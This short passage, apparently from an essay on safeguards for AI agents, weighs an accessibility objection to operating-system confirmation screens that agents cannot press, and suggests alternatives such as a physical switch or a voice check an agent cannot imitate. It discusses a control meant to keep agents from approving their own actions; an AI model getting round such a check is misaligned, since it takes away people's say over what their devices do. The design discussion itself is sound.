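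The strongest objection to a confirmation screen that agents can't operate is that some people depend on software to operate their devices. Someone who can't use a mouse or touchscreen may need an accessibility tool, or an agent, to press every button. An operating system that blocked all such software would take the decision away from the person it was meant to protect. It would have to offer these users another way to confirm, such as a physical switch or a voice check that the agent can't imitate.
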